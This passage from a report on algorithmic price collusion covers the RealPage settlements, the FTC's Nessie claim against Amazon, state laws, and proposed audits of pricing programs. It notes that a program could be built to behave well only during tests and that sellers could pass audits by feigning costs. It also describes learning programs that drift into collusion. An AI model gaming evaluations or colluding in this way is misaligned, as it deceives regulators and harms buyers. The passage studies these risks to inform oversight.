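RealPage sells rent-setting software to landlords. Renters sued it and about 50 large landlords in 2022 and 2023. Unlike Cendyn's hotels, RealPage's clients supplied private data on leases, renewals and vacancies, which the company pooled to recommend rents to all of them. In December 2023 a federal court in Tennessee let the case proceed. It declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, the way it would treat an ordinary cartel, but it found the pooling of private data persuasive evidence of an agreement. Haynes Boone's *Morrison, Issar and Houghtlin in Westlaw Today on Understanding Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the same distinction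 in other cases, where courts have allowed complaints about pooled private data but rejected complaints that competitors merely used the same software.

The renters' case has ended without a trial. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports, citing an October 15 filing, that the court has approved the settlements. The fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they broke the law.

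The Justice Department agreed in November 2025 to settle its case against RealPage, mainly by restricting the software's use of competitors' private data. Governments are also settling claims against landlords. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that the landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports settlements worth $9.3 million in the District of Columbia. Future cases could be harsher, since Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that the Justice Department expects criminal scrutiny of pricing tools.

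The "Project Nessie" case concerns a program used by a single firm, Amazon. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Nessie predicted whether the cheapest rival would follow if Amazon raised a price. If so, Amazon raised it, and if the rival did not follow, the program reversed the increase. The FTC says the program earned Amazon more than a billion dollars between 2016 and 2018, and that Amazon switched it off when regulators were paying attention.

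In September 2024 a federal judge let this claim proceed under the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't always require an agreement. The FTC still had to allege that Amazon intended to harm competition. The claim has yet to go to trial, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to keep a trial date in late March 2027.

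Some states have passed their own laws, and Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* describes two of them. A New York law signed in October 2025 forbids landlords to rely on software that pools competitors' data to recommend rents, lease terms or occupancy levels. RealPage has challenged a New York law in federal court, arguing that it could apply even to setting prices in Microsoft Excel. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing firms to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. The California law doesn't expressly exempt software that uses only public data, so it could cover a program like GuestRev. Both laws concern shared software and appear not to cover competitors that each train their own program.

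### Tests for retaliation

Harrington proposes a ban on pricing algorithms that sustain high prices through reward and punishment. An investigator would prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the program market data and recording what it charges. Harrington admits that it is an open question whether this would be practical.

Sethi thinks courts can act without a new law. They already recognise tacit agreements, in which sellers coordinate through an avoidable act that does nothing for buyers, such as the announcement at the dinner in Washington. He argues that using a collusive algorithm is such an act. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, had argued that firms should be free to use an algorithm for anything an employee could lawfully do. A related objection is that no court would forbid petrol station owners to watch each other's prices through binoculars. Sethi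 replies that binoculars help a seller compete as much as they help it collude, so a ban would stop both uses, whereas a court could order a firm to remove only the collusive part of a program.

He suggests a different test for each kind of software. If the software follows fixed rules, experts would read its code. If it teaches itself, they would run a copy in a simulated market and force a rival to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. For shared software, Sethi adopts a test that Harrington developed later. If the vendor is coordinating its clients, their prices should rise as more of the market signs up, because fewer outsiders remain to undercut them. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* adds that coordinated clients should also charge more on average than other sellers, and that the results could serve as evidence under Article 101.

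The test for self-learning programs is weaker than Sethi suggests. He treats the original result as confirmation that programs learn to punish a rival's price cuts, but Grondin and colleagues found that similar programs also cut their prices after a rival raises its price. A regulator should at least test how the program responds to price rises too, and calculate whether a rival could follow a more profitable plan without being punished.

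One of Sethi's remedies could backfire. He would forbid self-learning programs to keep a memory of rivals' past prices, since a program without memory can't punish earlier price cuts. But Asker and colleagues' programs had no such memory and still charged about four times the competitive price in the median run. If a firm complied by deleting all rivals' prices from its data, it would also make the omission that raised prices in Baek and colleagues' work. Sethi's other proposal, to build expected penalties into the program's goal, has better support, because a similar change brought prices close to the competitive level in Garra's experiment with language models.

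### Audits that don't look for threats

If high prices come from a learning error, an investigator may find no threat. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that works in this case too. They doubt that reading a neural network's code reveals much about its behaviour, and they note that simulations cover only a small share of the situations in which a program will operate. A firm could also design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests.

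Their audit instead uses records of what the program did in the real market. It measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with the best alternative, while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. Over $T$ rounds, this regret is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\;\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[u_t(p')-u_t(p)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$ and $u_t(p')$ is the profit that a price of $p'$ would have earned in that round. In the earlier market where each of two sellers sells $10 - 2p + r$ units at no cost, a seller that charges 5 alongside its rival earns 25 and could have earned 28.1 by charging 3.75. Its regret is 3.1 a round, whether it holds back because it fears a price war or because it misjudges demand.

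The auditor can estimate what other prices would have earned only if the program sometimes charged them. Hartline and colleagues therefore have programs choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. This randomness costs the seller a little profit, but it may also move prices towards the competitive level, since Wu and Zeevi's results suggest that enough independent variation in prices has this effect.

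The main weakness is that the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, so a seller passes if some plausible cost would justify its prices. In the example, a seller with a cost of $c$ per unit earns the most by charging

$$p = \frac{10 + r + 2c}{4}$$

When the rival charges 5, a price of 5 is therefore right for a seller with a cost of 2.50. A seller with no costs can charge the monopoly price and pass the audit by acting as if it had that cost. Passing would be harder if the market sometimes fell into a price war at 3.33, because that price fits a cost of zero and no single cost fits both prices. The audit may miss the most stable collusion, in which sellers never have to punish each other. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can pass by pretending to have high costs. They suggest a stricter rule for programs that platforms such as Airbnb recommend. If sellers report their costs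 to the program, regulators could require prices that are competitive at those costs.

Regulators could also set rules for the design of programs, such as requiring the assumption that raising a price never increases sales, which worked well in Asker and colleagues' simulated market. A design rule doesn't require anyone to prove what a particular program was doing, but a rule that suits one learning method may be useless for another.

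### The choice of model and vendor

Lee's experiments suggest that the choice of model is another cause, since language models from different developers set very different prices under the same instructions. A shop that chooses a model because it earned high profits in tests may raise prices for everyone without intending to. *Gibson* suggests that a court would see only parallel conduct if several competitors made the same choice separately.

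Vendors could test pricing products in a standard simulated market before selling them, and regulators could require them to publish the results. The tests should cover the whole product, because instructions and the way a firm connects a model to its shop also affect prices. Requiring competitors to use different models has less support, because Lee found no clear difference between markets where sellers used different models and markets where they all used the same one.

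Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, expects collusion through a data analytics company to be more effective than collusion through a traditional hub, and possibly harder to prove. Preventing one vendor from dominating a market may therefore be easier than proving a conspiracy later. Sethi wants agencies to closely examine mergers between pricing vendors. He cites the Justice Department's allegation that RealPage doubled its share of the market for rent-setting software to 80 percent by buying its largest competitor.

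### Who might be wrongly accused

Courts require an agreement partly to avoid punishing sellers that are competing. Some of Sethi's tests risk doing that. He would have experts check whether a program's code makes its price depend on a rival's. He says such dependence contradicts competition because competitive firms take the market price as given, but firms do so only where products are identical and there are many sellers. In the two-seller example, the most profitable price in a single round is $(10 + r)/4$, where $r$ is the rival's price, so even a seller that ignores future rounds should change its price by a quarter of any change in its rival's.

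Retaliation can also look like ordinary competition. If both sellers charge 5 and one cuts to 3.75, a rival that cares only about its profit in the next round will charge 3.44. A rival that punishes the cut by returning to the competitive price will charge 3.33. An investigator could hardly tell these responses apart. The rival's earlier price of 5 is more revealing, because undercutting would have earned it more. If the rival also reacts quickly to cuts, it is reasonable to suspect a threat. If it doesn't react to rivals' prices, a learning error is more likely.

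Sethi also claims that only coordination can make prices rise with the number of clients a vendor has, but this could also happen if a vendor sold each landlord a separate copy of a program that leaves out rivals' rents. If only one landlord in town uses the program, that landlord's rents may vary independently of rivals' rents, and the program will estimate demand well enough. As more landlords adopt it, their rents can start to move together, and each copy will then underestimate how many tenants a rent increase drives away. Rents would rise with adoption even though the vendor had not coordinated the landlords. Banning the software might still help tenants, but a finding of conspiracy would be wrong.

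A negligence rule, such as Schwartz's proposed duty of care for users of gullible programs, would let courts hold such firms liable without accusing them of conspiracy. They would then have to define a reasonable algorithm. It seems fair to expect firms to use programs that assume higher prices don't increase sales. It is less clear that a small shop is careless if it leaves out rivals' prices that it can't collect, especially when its profits match the program's forecasts.

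### Firms that never meant to collude

Harrington's two managers did not intend to fix prices and could not have known that their programs would. Sethi argues that this should not protect them. In his view, intent matters in antitrust law only as evidence of a practice's likely effects. A firm is already responsible for what its employees do, and making it responsible for its programs would give it a reason to check them. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, took the same position in a 2017 speech, warning businesses that they would be responsible for their automated systems.

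American courts have not gone that far. In *Ethyl* (1984), an appeals court held that, without a tacit agreement, the FTC Act covers such conduct only if there is some sign of oppressiveness, such as anticompetitive intent. The Nessie claim survived because the FTC could point to such signs. A self-learning program that discovered the same strategy would probably leave no such signs, so the firm could escape liability under both laws unless a court accepted Sethi's theory.

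Sethi's argument about incentives is strongest when a firm could have found the problem with a reasonable test, and weaker when researchers with full access to a program still disagree about whether it is punishing anyone. In such cases of disagreement, a court could order the firm to change the program without imposing damages or criminal penalties, which would protect buyers with less risk of injustice.

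### Judging the structure of a pricing system

Chen rejects the search for human-style collusion in pricing algorithms. She argues that these algorithms can harm buyers in ways that hardly resemble collusion, and that they neither simply carry out human decisions nor act as true agents with incentives of their own. She would instead examine whether a pricing system commits a firm to a fixed strategy for a long time, what data it uses, and whether an outside company supplies it to competitors. Regulators could then use rules on data and platform design alongside antitrust law.

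Two findings support her view. Brown and MacKay found that speed alone can raise prices, and an experiment by Normann and colleagues found that the same program kept prices much higher when sellers could not override it. A regulator could therefore forbid vendors from applying recommended prices automatically, whatever strategy the software follows.

Structural rules can also fail to prevent the harm they address. The RealPage settlement and the New York law both restrict pooled data, but Sethi, drawing on Harrington, argues that the danger lies in a vendor's goal of raising its clients' joint profit. A vendor with that goal can do without pooled data. In the two-seller example, it could start from the competitive price of 3.33, recommend slightly higher prices to both clients at once, and check each client's profit separately. Profit would rise from 22.2 to 24 at a price of 4 and to 25 at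 a price of 5, then fall to 24.75 at 5.50. The vendor would return to 5, the monopoly price, without combining the two sellers' records. Limiting shops to one price change a day would remove a fast seller's advantage, but customers would also wait longer for price cuts.
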